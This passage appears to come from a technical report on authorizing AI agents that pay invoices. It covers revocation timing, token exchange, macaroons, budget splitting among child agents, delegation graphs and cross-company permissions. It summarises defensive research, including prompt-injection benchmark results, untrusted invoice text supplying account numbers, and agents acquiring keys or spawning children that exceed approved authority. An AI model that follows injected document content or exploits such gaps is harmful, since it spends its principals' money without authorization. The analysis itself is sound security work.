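In each case, the visa still passes every check that depends only on its contents. The signature is genuine, the five minutes have not run out, and the payment, including the old account number, matches the digest. Programmers call this problem *time of check to time of use*. Software establishes a fact, and the fact changes before the software relies on it. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, written by Bucci, Caballero and Karp for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, applies the idea to permissions, where authority checked at the time of issue may no longer exist when the agent acts. This can happen without an attacker, even when every component works as designed.

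The company would not want the same outcome in all three cases. A dispute should stop the payment, and a changed account should stop it at least until an employee has telephoned the supplier. The manager's departure is less clear. If she took another job, most companies would honor her earlier approvals, but if they dismissed her for taking bribes, they would want to review her recent approvals.

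### Expiry, revocation, version numbers and a fresh check

| Response | Account changes at 10:01 | Approver leaves at 10:02 | Buyer disputes invoice at 10:03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute expiry | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Revocation list | Caught if somebody lists this visa in time | Caught if somebody lists this visa in time | Caught if somebody lists this visa in time |
| Policy version number | Missed | Missed | Missed |
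| Fresh check at 10:04 | Caught if the decision point reads the register | Caught only if a rule covers approvers who have left | Caught if the buyer has recorded the dispute |

Expiry limits how long a mistake can last, but it is unrelated to the mistake's cause. Bucci and colleagues argue that a permission should end when its justification ends, however long the issuer meant it to last. They treat a time limit as a practical aid that shortens the time an unjustified permission can be used and leaves fewer permissions to track. A 30-second visa would have expired before 10:04, and the agent would have had to request another. That helps only if the issuer obtains a new decision for each request instead of renewing the visa from the 10:00 approval.

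A *revocation list* contains the visas that are no longer valid, and the gateway checks it before each payment. Getting the right visa onto the list is difficult because the buyer who disputes INV-4471 probably doesn't know that a visa exists. Software therefore has to find every live visa for that invoice, supplier or approver. Updates to the list also take time to reach the gateway. If the gateway downloads a copy every 30 seconds, it may approve a payment using a copy that is 29 seconds old.

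The company must also decide what the gateway should do when it can't obtain the list. Bucci and colleagues observe that most systems carry on when they can't complete a check, and they recommend refusing by default. They accept exceptions, such as emergency access, if the designers justify them in advance. Refusing a supplier payment delays it for a short time.

Policy version numbers work well when the company changes its rules, but none of the three events changes a rule, so the version number stays the same. The company could also put version numbers on the supplier record and the invoice, so that any edit to either would invalidate the visa. This is crude, because even correcting the supplier's phone number would block the payment, but it is safer than letting a payment go through on outdated information.

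A fresh check, such as the gateway's final recheck, applies the current rules to the current data. It's the only one of the four that can respond to all three events without anyone having to look for visas. But it still depends on the data being up to date. If nobody has opened the supplier's letter, the register still contains the old account and the payment goes through.

The buyer may record the dispute just after the gateway has checked, so even a perfect check leaves a small gap. Bucci and colleagues describe this race between using a permission and withdrawing it as unavoidable. The two events happen on different machines, and messages between machines take time, so there may be no agreed order. The company can at least impose one by making the dispute and the gateway's claim update the same invoice record. The gateway then refuses the payment if the dispute was recorded first. Otherwise,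 the buyer sees that a payment is under way and knows to ask for the money back.

### How many actions can follow a withdrawal?

With a single-use visa, at most one action can follow a withdrawal. A permission that the agent can use repeatedly is much worse if the gateway checks only its signature and expiry. For an agent that takes *r* actions a second with *L* seconds left on its permission, the largest number of actions after withdrawal is

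N = r × L

At two actions a second, the figures are:

| Lifetime | Most actions after withdrawal | Average, if withdrawal comes at a random moment | Permissions needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1,800 | 900 | 96 |
| 60 seconds | 120 | 60 | 1,440 |

If the gateway also receives a revocation list every *D* seconds, the formula uses the smaller of *L* and *D* in place of *L*. A list every ten seconds would cut the maximum to 20 for either lifetime.

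A limit on the total can be more effective than either. The bounded visa described earlier allowed €150,000 of payments. The agent could make eight payments of €18,400, over four seconds, before the limit stopped it, whether the visa had one minute left or fourteen. For actions with no price, such as reading files, the issuer can limit their number instead.

Shorter lifetimes also mean more work for the issuer. A thousand agents with 60-second permissions send it about 17 renewal requests a second. If the issuer fails, every agent stops within a minute. A gateway can check a signed permission without contacting a central service, but much of that advantage is lost when agents need a new permission from the issuer every minute.

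### Signed permission or live lookup?

If agents must contact a central service every minute anyway, the gateway could check each action with that service. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue for this in *Overlaying Governance*. They object that a token's contents are fixed when it is issued, while agents take actions that nobody listed beforehand and pass work to other agents. They propose storing permissions as relationships in a database and evaluating them at each request.

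This approach, *relationship-based access control*, predates agents. Google uses it in a system called Zanzibar, and Ibrahim and Li built on OpenFGA, an open-source system of the same kind. A check is a question about membership:

Check(u, ℓ, o) is true if and only if u ∈ Users(o, ℓ)

Here *u* is a person or agent, *o* is a resource such as a bank account, and Users(*o*, ℓ) is everyone who currently has relationship ℓ to it, such as "may pay from". Ibrahim and Li leave the existing rules for people alone and add agents through a second route:

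new permission = old permission ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents with delegated authority)

An agent gains access by that route only if it belongs to both sets in the brackets. For the accounts-payable agent, the database might record that the finance manager may pay from the company's operating account, that she has delegated this to the agent until 18:00, and that the agent has an active session in supplier payments, the area to which the account belongs. If an administrator deletes any of these relationships, the next check fails without anyone having to find and cancel a token.

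Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent loses access once no person remains who has the permission, has a valid chain of delegation to the agent, and is matched by an active session in the right area. Removing the finance manager therefore doesn't end the agent's access if the chief financial officer has delegated the same authority to it. The proof also applies only to what the database records, so it doesn't cover the delay if the personnel department takes two days to record a departure.

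To measure the added delay, they generated artificial data resembling Google Drive and Slack and ran 1,000 operations on each dataset. In the largest dataset, with about 786,000 relationships, adding agents raised the median check time from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds, but the mean rose to 2.2 times its previous value. A minority of checks must therefore have become much slower, but the researchers do not report how long the slowest took.

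The comparison is also slightly unfair to their design, because the runs with agents mixed checks with updates, while the runs without agents contained only checks. Some of the extra time may therefore come from the updates. More importantly, the updates only added relationships, so the tests didn't measure how soon a withdrawal takes effect.

| | Signed permission | Live lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Correct when the issuer signed it | Correct as of the last update the service received |
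| Delay | A calculation on the gateway | A query for each action, with a median under 7 ms in Ibrahim and Li's tests, plus the network |
| If the central service fails | Permissions work until they expire | Every action stops, or goes ahead unchecked |
| Use at another company | Anyone with the issuer's public key can check it | The other company needs access to the service |

The two approaches overlap more than they seem to in this argument. Ibrahim and Li's system still accepts signed tokens, which carry facts such as "this user has delegated to this agent" for it to verify and store. Ibrahim and Li also suggest caching to make lookups faster. But a gateway that reuses an answer for 60 seconds has in effect created a 60-second permission, and at the rate above, an agent could take up to 120 actions after its access is withdrawn.

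For INV-4471, the company should use both a visa that fixes the payment and a lookup that checks whether the facts behind that payment still hold. The gateway already has to contact a shared record to claim the visa, so the lookup adds little delay and hardly any new dependence. The lookup could not replace the visa, because a permission such as "may pay from the operating account" leaves the amount and the payee open, as an API key does.

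The choice is harder between companies. Ibrahim and Li assume one central system that every participant trusts. If the agent presents a visa to a supplier's ordering system to cancel an order, the supplier can verify the signature but can't see whether the agent's company still wants the order cancelled. The company could offer a small status service that reports only whether a given visa is still valid, without exposing its staff or internal relationships. Otherwise the two companies have to rely on a short expiry and agree who pays for anything that goes wrong before the visa expires.

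### When the purpose ends before the permission

A live lookup can confirm that an agent still has permission even when nobody wants the work done any more. Suppose a company lets an agent read its transport contracts until the company has chosen a new courier. The company signs with a courier on Tuesday, but the agent is still reading on Wednesday. Every request succeeds because the agent's token is valid and its manager still has access to the contracts. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution". Automatic renewal makes it worse, since software can refresh a token overnight for a job that somebody cancelled the previous afternoon.

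Identity specialists also give a subtler example. An analyst authorises an agent to audit her team's travel expenses. While the audit is still running, the company makes her a required approver for one of the reports. The agent is now auditing on her behalf a report that she must also approve, which breaks the separation of duties. The agent's token remains valid because the change took place in the expense system, which did not notify the identity system.

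Some people conclude from such cases that companies need a new kind of control, one that governs the task as a whole. But a fresh policy check can handle the conflicted reviewer. The rule is short:

deny if principal(visa) ∈ current approvers(report)

The decision point needs the identity of the person the agent is acting for, which is in the visa, and the report's current approvers, who are listed in the expense system. The likely mistake is to compare the list of approvers with the agent's own account. That account isn't on the list, so the check would find no conflict. A company that already applies this rule to its employees has to apply it to the person behind the agent.

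The courier case is harder because no ordinary rule about reading contracts refers to the choice of a courier. The company needs a record of who started the task, what it is for, what ends it and whether it is still open. With that record, a fresh check can refuse the agent on Wednesday. The argument about purpose is therefore a good reason to store more information, but less of a reason to build a separate control. Bucci and colleagues come close to this view when they write that protocols for sending such signals between services largely exist, but that there is no standard source for the task's status.

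The agent must not be able to alter the task record, just as it must not be able to alter the policy. Somebody also has to define when the task ends, in terms that software can detect. For example, a task can run "until we sign a courier contract" because the contract system records the signature. No system records when "we understand why transport costs rose", so a task with that ending needs an expiry date and a person who decides whether to extend it.

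Payments are easier than research in this respect. The visa for INV-4471 exists to settle one invoice, and the accounting system already records whether that invoice is open, disputed or paid.

### The Decentralized Identity Foundation's threat model

Bucci and colleagues list five ways delegated authority can fail even when the technology works, and argue that each gets worse over time. The invoice examples here are illustrations.

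| Authority was not properly... | In the invoice case | Effect of time |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | The agent may pay any supplier, although it needs to pay only one | The job finishes, but the permission remains |
| Attested | No record connects the payment with the approval | The company shuts down the agent that held the missing details |
| Enforced | The gateway checks authority only when the agent logs in | More changes since the last check |
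| Authenticated | A thief has the agent's key | More payments before anybody notices |
| Interpreted | "Clear the backlog" meant undisputed invoices only | Disputed invoices join the backlog |

One cited case supports binding the permission to the action. A system signed the authorisation and the request separately, and an attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. The developers fixed this with a single signature covering both. In another case, an agent and a person wrote a draft internet standard about these failures and submitted it through GitHub. The contributor's account was valid, but the working group had not authorised the submission and learned of it from an automated Slack message.

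The most unusual proposal in the threat model is that every check should consider whether the person who gave the authority can still change or withdraw it. Existing systems assume that they can. Bucci and colleagues define five conditions for that person: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. If the finance manager is temporarily unavailable because she is on a flight, her earlier instructions stand. If she is impaired, the system accepts no new instructions from her and permits only what she authorised in advance for that situation. If she becomes unresponsive, authority passes to somebody she has named.

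This makes most sense for a private person whose agent pays bills or manages medical appointments. The authors have such people in mind, and cite the more than 55 million people in the United States who are over 65, and legal arrangements such as powers of attorney. A company usually has deputies and personnel records already. To handle the case of the manager who left at 10:02, the decision point needs access to her employment status and a rule about approvals by former employees.

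The proposal also carries a risk, because the system would partly infer a person's condition from their responsiveness and patterns of behaviour. A mistake could take control away from someone who is merely busy or behaving differently, and an impostor might try to cause such a mistake. Bucci and colleagues say that who should have the power to decide is an open legal question. Their document is an editor's draft that refers to a working demonstration but gives no error rates. It is more useful as a list of things to check than as evidence that any particular check works.

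### Authority the agent gains during a task

An agent can also acquire authority that did not exist when the issuer signed the visa, by doing what the visa allows. Suppose the company gives the accounts-payable agent a visa to open a free account on a supplier's website so that it can download invoices. The website returns an access key that also lets the agent place orders. The agent has done exactly what the visa permitted, but it can now spend money in a way that nobody approved.

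Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, propose keeping anything an agent acquires in quarantine until a second decision. They published the design in September 2026, and it has six stages:

1. **Propose.** The agent asks to open the account, and the system checks that it may.
2. **Reserve.** The system sets aside any money or quota the request will use.
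3. **Dispatch.** A broker, which stands between the agent and the website, sends the request.
4. **Quarantine.** The website returns the key, and the broker stores it where the agent can't reach it.
5. **Resolve.** The broker's software asks the website what the key can actually do. If it can't find out, it must assume the most the key could do or refuse it.
6. **Activate.** The system decides whether the agent may have this authority, taking into account what it already has.

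If the key can only download invoices, the agent receives a reference to it and never the key itself. If the key can also place orders, it stays in quarantine.

Zhu and Wang show why checking the original request is not enough. Let *z* be everything the company knows about the transaction: who asked, the price, the website, the order and the receipt. Suppose *z* is the same whether the website returns a harmless key or a dangerous one. Any rule *f* that uses only *z* gives the same answer *f(z)* in both cases, so it either activates the dangerous key or refuses the harmless one. The company therefore has to inspect the key or have a reliable guarantee of the most the key can do.

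A spending budget isn't enough to limit an agent's authority, because authority can be free. In one example, an agent uses four aliases to enrol four free workers although the limit is one. In another, it buys a credential, gets a refund and buys a second. The refund restores its budget but leaves the first credential working, so the agent has two when the limit is one. The design therefore tracks payment, delivery and authority separately, and it counts the old credential against the limit until the provider confirms that it no longer works.

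The limits also apply to combinations of permissions. A company may allow an agent to read confidential data or to publish on the internet, but not both. A system that checks new permissions one at a time would allow both. Zhu and Wang evaluate each new permission together with everything already active under the same issuer, controlling party and policy version, so the agent can't avoid the limits by starting a new task.

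Even after activation, each use requires a single-use permit, much like an execution visa. The system checks this permit again as the action takes effect. The permit contains version numbers for the policy, the identities, the acquired resource and several other things, and it fails if any of them changes between preparation and use. The system can therefore detect changes that the policy version number alone would not reveal.

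The tests covered five kinds of resource: paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and new agents. The reference program accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A separately written checker gave the same results on these and on 40 further cases, and it rejected all 89 records that Zhu and Wang had tampered with. They then connected parts of two real coding agents, Codex and Gemini, to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorised request to start a container.

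As with ZeroGate and KedgeFlow, the designers chose the test cases. The tests used no live payments or cloud services, and no language model decided what to do. The design also needs a provider that reliably reports what a key can do and a broker that can keep the key from the agent. Zhu and Wang rule out activating resources that don't meet these conditions. A description on a help page would not count as reliable evidence of what a key can do.

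Some providers already separate the two decisions. Amazon's cloud service has one permission for starting a server and another for giving the server a particular role, and Google's has a similar rule. Where such controls exist, a company can use them without building the whole design. An even simpler option for an accounts-payable agent is to have an employee open the supplier account, choose the key with the narrowest permissions available and store it in the gateway.

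## How does authority pass from a person to an agent and on to other agents?

The finance manager is authorized to pay INV-4471, but the accounts-payable agent has no authority of its own to do so. It has to use hers, and it may pass part of the job to other agents, such as one that checks bank details and one that submits payments. This is *delegation*, in which one party gives another some of its authority to act on its behalf. After two or three handovers, the gateway still has to establish whose authority a payment rests on and whether any handover expanded that authority.

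### Acting as the manager or on her behalf

An agent can also use the manager's authority through *impersonation*, in which its token identifies only the manager to the payment system. With delegation, the token identifies both the manager and the agent acting for her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can exchange a token it already has for either kind.

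The agent sends the issuer a *subject token*, which represents the manager, and can add an *actor token*, which represents the agent itself. The issuer checks them, applies the company's policy and returns a new token for the payments gateway. A request with only a subject token can only produce impersonation. If the agent sends both, the issuer can name both parties in the new token:

| Field | Impersonation | Delegation |
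|---|---|---|
| `sub` (on whose behalf) | finance-manager | finance-manager |
| `act` (who is acting) | Absent | accounts-payable-agent |
| `aud` (who should accept it) | payments-gateway | payments-gateway |
| `scope` (what it allows) | create_payment | create_payment |

The scope still allows any payment, so a visa would add the invoice, the amount and the account.

Impersonation can defeat the maker-checker rule. An agent that can impersonate both a clerk and the finance manager can enter INV-4471 as the clerk and release it as the manager, and the payment system records two different people. With delegation, the same agent appears in the `act` field both times, so the payment system can refuse the release. Impersonation is useful mainly for old systems that recognise only employees, and a company that relies on it should record elsewhere which agent acted.

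The manager's token can also contain a `may_act` field naming who may act for her. If it names the accounts-payable agent, the issuer can refuse a request from any other program. The issuer should also authenticate whoever requests the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone who steals the manager's token could exchange it for further tokens.

If the accounts-payable agent hands the payment to a second agent, the issuer can place one `act` field inside another:

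`"sub":"finance-manager","act":{"sub":"payment-submitter","act":{"sub":"accounts-payable-agent"}}`

The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. Under the standard, the gateway must not use the inner name in its access decision, because earlier actors are "informational only". If the company suspends the accounts-payable agent at 10:02, a gateway that follows this rule can't refuse the payment just because that agent's name appears in the inner `act`.

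Token exchange lets a company record a chain of delegation, but leaves the limits on that chain to the issuer. The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. An issuer can cancel the new token when the old one becomes invalid, but the standard doesn't require it to. The standard also doesn't require the new token to allow less than the old one.

### Macaroons: adding restrictions that nobody downstream can remove

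*Attenuation* means narrowing authority at each delegation so that it can never grow. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues showed in *Macaroons* (2014) how the holder of a token can do this without contacting the issuer. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called *caveats*, and a signature. Whoever holds it can add a caveat and compute a new signature, using the old one as the key.

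Suppose the payment service creates a macaroon with a secret key *K*, and the accounts-payable agent later restricts it to one invoice:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount ≤ 20,000")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "invoice = INV-4471")

The service gives the accounts-payable agent the identifier, the first caveat and s₁. The agent adds the second caveat, replaces s₁ with s₂ and passes the result on. When a payment request arrives, the service recomputes the chain from *K* and compares the result with s₂. It then checks that the payment satisfies each caveat.

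The payment-submitting agent can add a third caveat because it has s₂. It can't remove the second caveat, because that would take s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. It could add "amount ≤ 50,000", but this would change nothing because every caveat has to hold. But the accounts-payable agent still has its broader macaroon, so anyone who steals that copy isn't bound by the later restriction.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the accounts-payable agent might require confirmation from the approval service that the finance manager has approved INV-4471. The holder of the macaroon must then get a second macaroon, called a *discharge*, from the approval service and tie it to the original before sending both. Tying them together prevents a fraudulent website that receives them from attaching the discharge to a macaroon of its own. If the manager withdraws her approval,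 the approval service stops issuing discharges, and because a discharge may last only seconds, the original macaroon soon becomes useless.

Only the service that created a macaroon can check it, because the check requires *K*. A gateway that held *K* could also forge macaroons, as with MacGuire's HMAC records. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and outline a version with public keys. They also concede that the only real advantages of macaroons over earlier public-key systems are speed and ease of adoption. Anyone who obtains a copy of a macaroon can use it, unless a caveat ties it to the holder's key.

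A more serious problem for an agent that makes many payments is that a caveat applies to one request at a time. The service can see from the request that a payment is below €20,000, but it needs a count stored outside the macaroon to enforce "no more than ten payments".

### AgentCap's tokens

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, put a count into the token itself. In their design, a policy engine decides on each tool call and issues a short-lived token, and a separate gateway checks the token before the call reaches the tool. The token is a list of 13 items:

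τ = ⟨j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ⟩

The token contains its own identifier *j*, the agent *u*, the action *a*, the resource *r*, the declared intent *i*, the session *s*, and the agent's trust score θ. It also contains the issue time *q*, the expiry time *e*, the number *b* of calls allowed, the permissions *P* that the agent must already hold, the groups *G* of permissions that the agent may not combine, and a reference ρ to the decision record. The model supplies the intent, which only ties the token to one of the purposes on the policy's list.

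The sample banking policy allows one transfer within 30 seconds, and only after the agent has checked the balance. Before issuing the token, the policy engine also checks where the recipient's account number came from. The engine rejects the request if the number appears only in an untrusted document, such as the PDF of INV-4471, but the payment can go ahead if the number also appears in a trusted source.

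The 13 items do not include the amount, the payee or an action digest. The gateway checks that the call matches the token's action and resource, which for a payment might be "write" and "bank_account/transfers". The design therefore relies on trusted software around the agent to send the gateway the same call that the policy engine approved. An execution visa for INV-4471 would let the gateway check this directly.

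An agent's trust score starts at 0.8 and is multiplied by 0.7 each time the policy engine refuses a request or the surrounding software reports an anomaly. In the default configuration, an agent loses permission to write after two such events and all its permissions after three.

The sample policy is much stricter about payments, requiring a score of at least 0.8 to send money. One refusal would reduce the score to 0.56. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the remaining gap to 1, so the agent would need 79 normal outcomes before it could pay anyone again. An attacker could therefore block payments by sending an invoice that provokes one forbidden request. Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings without blocking a legitimate request, but each trial contained only one legitimate request.

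### What a child agent may receive

An agent with an AgentCap token can delegate to a child agent in the same session. Write *d* for the number of further handovers allowed, and mark the child's values with a prime. The child's token must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The child covers the same action and resource as its parent. It cannot allow more calls or expire later, and it has fewer remaining handovers (*d*). Because *d* falls with each handover, no chain can continue forever. The company's policy must also allow the delegating agent's type to delegate to the receiving agent's type, for example a supervisor to a worker.

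When the child makes a call, the gateway works back through the chain. It verifies each agent's signature, compares each token with a record of the parent's limits at the time of delegation, and checks that no token has been revoked. Finally, it verifies the policy engine's signature on the first token. It repeats all these checks for every call.

Requiring delegated authority to keep the same action and resource prevents it from growing, but also limits how far a parent can narrow it. An agent with access to all supplier payments can't give its child access to INV-4471 alone unless the policy already treats that invoice as a separate resource. With a macaroon, the agent could add a caveat restricting the child to that invoice.

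### AgentCap's results

Suresh and Gao tested the gate against prompt injection on two public benchmarks, running 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
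| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

AgentCap greatly reduced the number of successful attacks, but it also lowered the task completion rate by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no attack. Some of the attacks that still worked were aimed only at producing a misleading text reply, which a gate on tools can't stop. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect, or came through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

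The researchers wrote the policies from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, then froze them before testing. A finance department can't list its future tasks so precisely, and would probably have to choose between more refusals and looser rules. Each figure also comes from a single run using the benchmarks' own attacks, and an attacker who had studied the policy might succeed more often.

The evidence on delegation comes from a suite of software tests and nine scripted attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in another session, all of which AgentCap rejected. None of the figures above measures delegation. Checking a three-level delegation chain took a median of 0.15 milliseconds, so speed is no reason for a company to skip the check.

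### Ten payments become thirty

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has a token for ten payments and creates three children, each with a token for ten. Every child obeys the rule, because its limit is no higher than its parent's. If the gateway counts each token separately, the children can make 30 payments, and the parent can still make its own ten. If each child then creates three children with the same limit, and each of those creates three more, the parent has 39 descendants. The parent and its descendants could together make 400 payments without any token exceeding its limit.

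Suresh and Gao's rule compares each child with its parent but does not add up the siblings' budgets. The gateway checks a token's remaining budget, but Suresh and Gao do not say whether a payment by one child reduces what the parent or the other children can spend. A developer could build AgentCap with a shared count of spending, but the published rule does not require one.

*AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegation between agents, acknowledges the same gap, describing its budgets as "per-token authorization ceilings, not running balances". The component that checks the token does not track cumulative spending, so the software running the agents has to enforce the total.

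One remedy is to divide the budget. In *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for agents that work together, a child's allowance comes out of its parent's. The accounts-payable agent could split its ten payments among its three children as four, three and three, leaving none for itself. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent with ten payments could have given a child minus five and ended up with fifteen. The developers have fixed this.

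Dividing the budget can leave a child with payments it doesn't need, for example when it finds only one invoice to pay. *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that extend their own abilities, treats the allowance as a loan that returns to the parent when the child finishes. The published guarantee covers one batch of loans at a time. For payments, the child must return only those it has not made. Otherwise the parent could lend the same ten payments to one child after another.

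A shared count avoids both problems. *FactGate* (2026), which limits how much data agents can extract from a database, records extraction by a whole family of agents in one ledger, so creating more children does not raise the limit. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, combines the two approaches by reserving each child's limit from the parent's remaining budget and also charging the child's spending to the parent.

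For supplier payments, the gateway could keep one count of the payments remaining under the original token and reduce it in the same indivisible operation that claims a visa. Every gateway would then have to access that count before it could pay. A fast child agent could use all ten payments before the others start, so the company may also want a smaller limit for each child.

Agents can exceed even a correctly divided budget when a reply is lost. Suppose a parent agent divides a budget of ten payments among its children. One child submits a payment, receives a timeout and returns its allowance as unused. The parent lends that allowance to another child, which pays a different invoice, and then the original payment goes through. If the other nine payments are also made, the agents have made 11 payments from a budget of ten. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent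 Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) address this by turning the allowance into a reservation before the agent sends anything. The reservation fixes the action, the maximum charge, the recipient and the idempotency key, and the gateway verifies a signed permit before accepting the request. Spending stayed within the budget in the crashes, retries and network splits they evaluated.

Delegating an exact visa can cause the same problem. If three agents each receive a derived visa for INV-4471 with a new one-use number, the gateway may accept all three. Every derived visa must therefore keep the original one-use number, so that the first claim blocks the others. Letting child agents propose payments but never hold a budget is even simpler, because only the decision point then keeps count.

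### Revocation when an agent serves two chains

Suppose the accounts-payable agent and a travel-expenses agent both use one account checker, which calls a sanctions-screening agent at another company. The finance manager withdraws the accounts-payable agent's delegation to the checker. Software that revokes everything below that point would also stop the travel payments, although nobody has withdrawn the travel-expenses agent's delegation.

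Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose authority. They draw the delegations as a graph *G*, with an arrow from each party to the agent it authorises. Let reach(*G*) be all the agents connected by valid arrows to a trusted starting point, such as the finance manager. If the company withdraws arrow *e*, the agents that lose authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

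The symbol "\\" means "without". Software lists every agent reachable before the withdrawal, then removes from that list every agent still reachable afterward. The agents left on the list lose their authority. The account checker and the screening agent keep theirs because they can still be reached through the travel-expenses agent.

If the company withdraws both delegations to the checker at once, the software must remove both before it recalculates. If it calculated the effect of each withdrawal separately and combined the results, it would revoke nobody, because each calculation would leave the other path to the checker in place. In random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets of withdrawals that Liu and colleagues sampled.

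VERA was also tested on delegations recorded from 500 workflow runs in LangGraph. In each of 320 cases where the affected agent had another valid delegation path, VERA kept the agent active, while revoking the whole branch stopped it. Revocation that covered only one company's records made the opposite error. It missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where an agent elsewhere should have lost its authority.

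These perfect scores follow almost directly from the definition, so they mainly confirm that the code implements the definition correctly. A survey of 28 public LangGraph applications gives a better indication of how often the problem might arise. Of the 47 workflow graphs extracted from these applications, 31 contained an agent or step with more than one parent. However, these graphs show the order of work, not necessarily who authorised whom.

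A company that receives a revocation can use signed records to check the result without asking a central service. Each agent's owner signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted, so nobody can hide a delegation that keeps it active. The company verifies this evidence when it receives the revocation and can reuse the result for later calls. Verification took about 0.46 seconds for 2,000 agents.

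VERA assumes that any one valid path is enough to authorise an agent. If finance and purchasing must both authorise the checker, the company needs a different formula that stops the checker when either authorisation is lost. The calculation must also treat each permission separately, so that a surviving path for reading travel receipts doesn't preserve access to supplier payments. If an attacker has taken over the checker, the company should revoke the checker itself, however many paths remain. VERA doesn't specify how quickly notice of a withdrawal reaches every gateway.

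The checker may already have started a supplier payment when the manager withdraws the accounts-payable agent's delegation. The checker is still authorised through the travel-expenses agent, but it should not use that authority to finish the payment. If it did, it would be a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) builds on VERA to cover such unfinished work, which can continue only under a new proof of authority that excludes the withdrawn delegation. A visa should therefore identify the delegation chain it came from, and the gateway should check that chain rather than whether the agent is still active somewhere.

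### When the receiver is another company

Within one company, the issuer and the gateway can share a policy and a database, but another company has access to neither. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) examines what the other company would need through two scenarios, one about insurance claims and one about parts for defence and aerospace. Madhira constructed both from industry experience, so they help identify requirements but do not test a working system.

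In the first, an insurer called MegaInsure gives its negotiating agent permission to settle car claims for between $500 and $5,000 on one day. The agent contacts a repair shop, BodyShopCo, about a $3,200 settlement. Before accepting, the shop's software has to establish that:

1. MegaInsure signed the permission, and the signature is genuine.
2. The shop trusts MegaInsure to grant this kind of permission.
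3. The permission names the shop as an intended recipient.
4. The agent holds the key that belongs to the named agent.
5. The permission has not expired, and MegaInsure has not revoked it.
6. The action, date, claim type and amount all fall within its limits.
7. The request satisfies the shop's own rules, which here require a claim number.

If the agent proposes $7,500, the sixth check fails. The shop's own rules can only narrow the permission. The second check, whether the issuer had the right to grant the permission, is easy to overlook because a genuine signature establishes only who issued it. In the aerospace scenario, the receiver may need assurance from both a technical standards body and an export-control authority.

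Two companies can carry out every check correctly and still disagree about what the permission allows. Madhira notes that OAuth leaves much of a permission's business meaning to the receiving system. If MegaInsure calls the amount `settlementAmount` and the shop's software calls it `claim_total`, the shop can't apply the limit and should refuse the request. A worse problem arises if both call it "amount" but the insurer means the sum before tax and the shop means the sum after tax, because the check then succeeds with the wrong number.

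A similar misunderstanding could arise in the aerospace scenario, where an agent follows a component from supplier to supplier and collects certificates of its origin and tests. The agent is permitted to show these certificates to "certified auditors", among others, but a supplier and a customer may recognise different certifying bodies. A mistake could expose the names of a supplier's own suppliers, and nobody may notice until an investigation years later.

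Bucci and Lu write in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that systems often transmit only some of the conditions attached to a delegation. A finance manager may approve an order "if the goods arrive by Friday", but the token that reaches the supplier may contain only the price. The supplier then accepts the order on terms the manager didn't authorise.

Madhira proposes a shared core vocabulary, with additional terms for each industry, and four basic kinds of limit: numbers, times, lists and text patterns. The receiver must refuse any limit it doesn't recognise or can't compare with the request. This makes misunderstandings less likely to cost money, but legitimate requests will fail until both companies adopt the same version of the vocabulary.

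A common vocabulary does not solve the budget problem. One of Madhira's examples is an agent that may place orders of up to $2,000 each and $50,000 a week in total. If it orders $30,000 of goods from each of two suppliers in one week, each supplier sees only its own $30,000, which is within the limit, but the agent has spent $60,000. To enforce the weekly limit, the suppliers would have to check a running total that the buyer keeps or has approved.

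Existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across the different kinds of OAuth token, according to the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026). A second draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), finds no common rules for preserving and validating the delegation path through several token exchanges. It proposes six formats, some of which disclose only part of the chain, so a company doesn't have to reveal all its internal agents to a supplier.

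Madhira advises companies not to delegate authority to each other's agents by default. Each company should authorise its own agents, which then request services from one another. If the buyer's accounts-payable agent finds an error in INV-4471, it asks the supplier's agent for a corrected invoice, and the supplier's agent issues one on the supplier's authority. Neither agent receives the other's permissions. This makes it clearer who is responsible for each action, and a break-in at the supplier gives the attacker no authority to spend the buyer's money.

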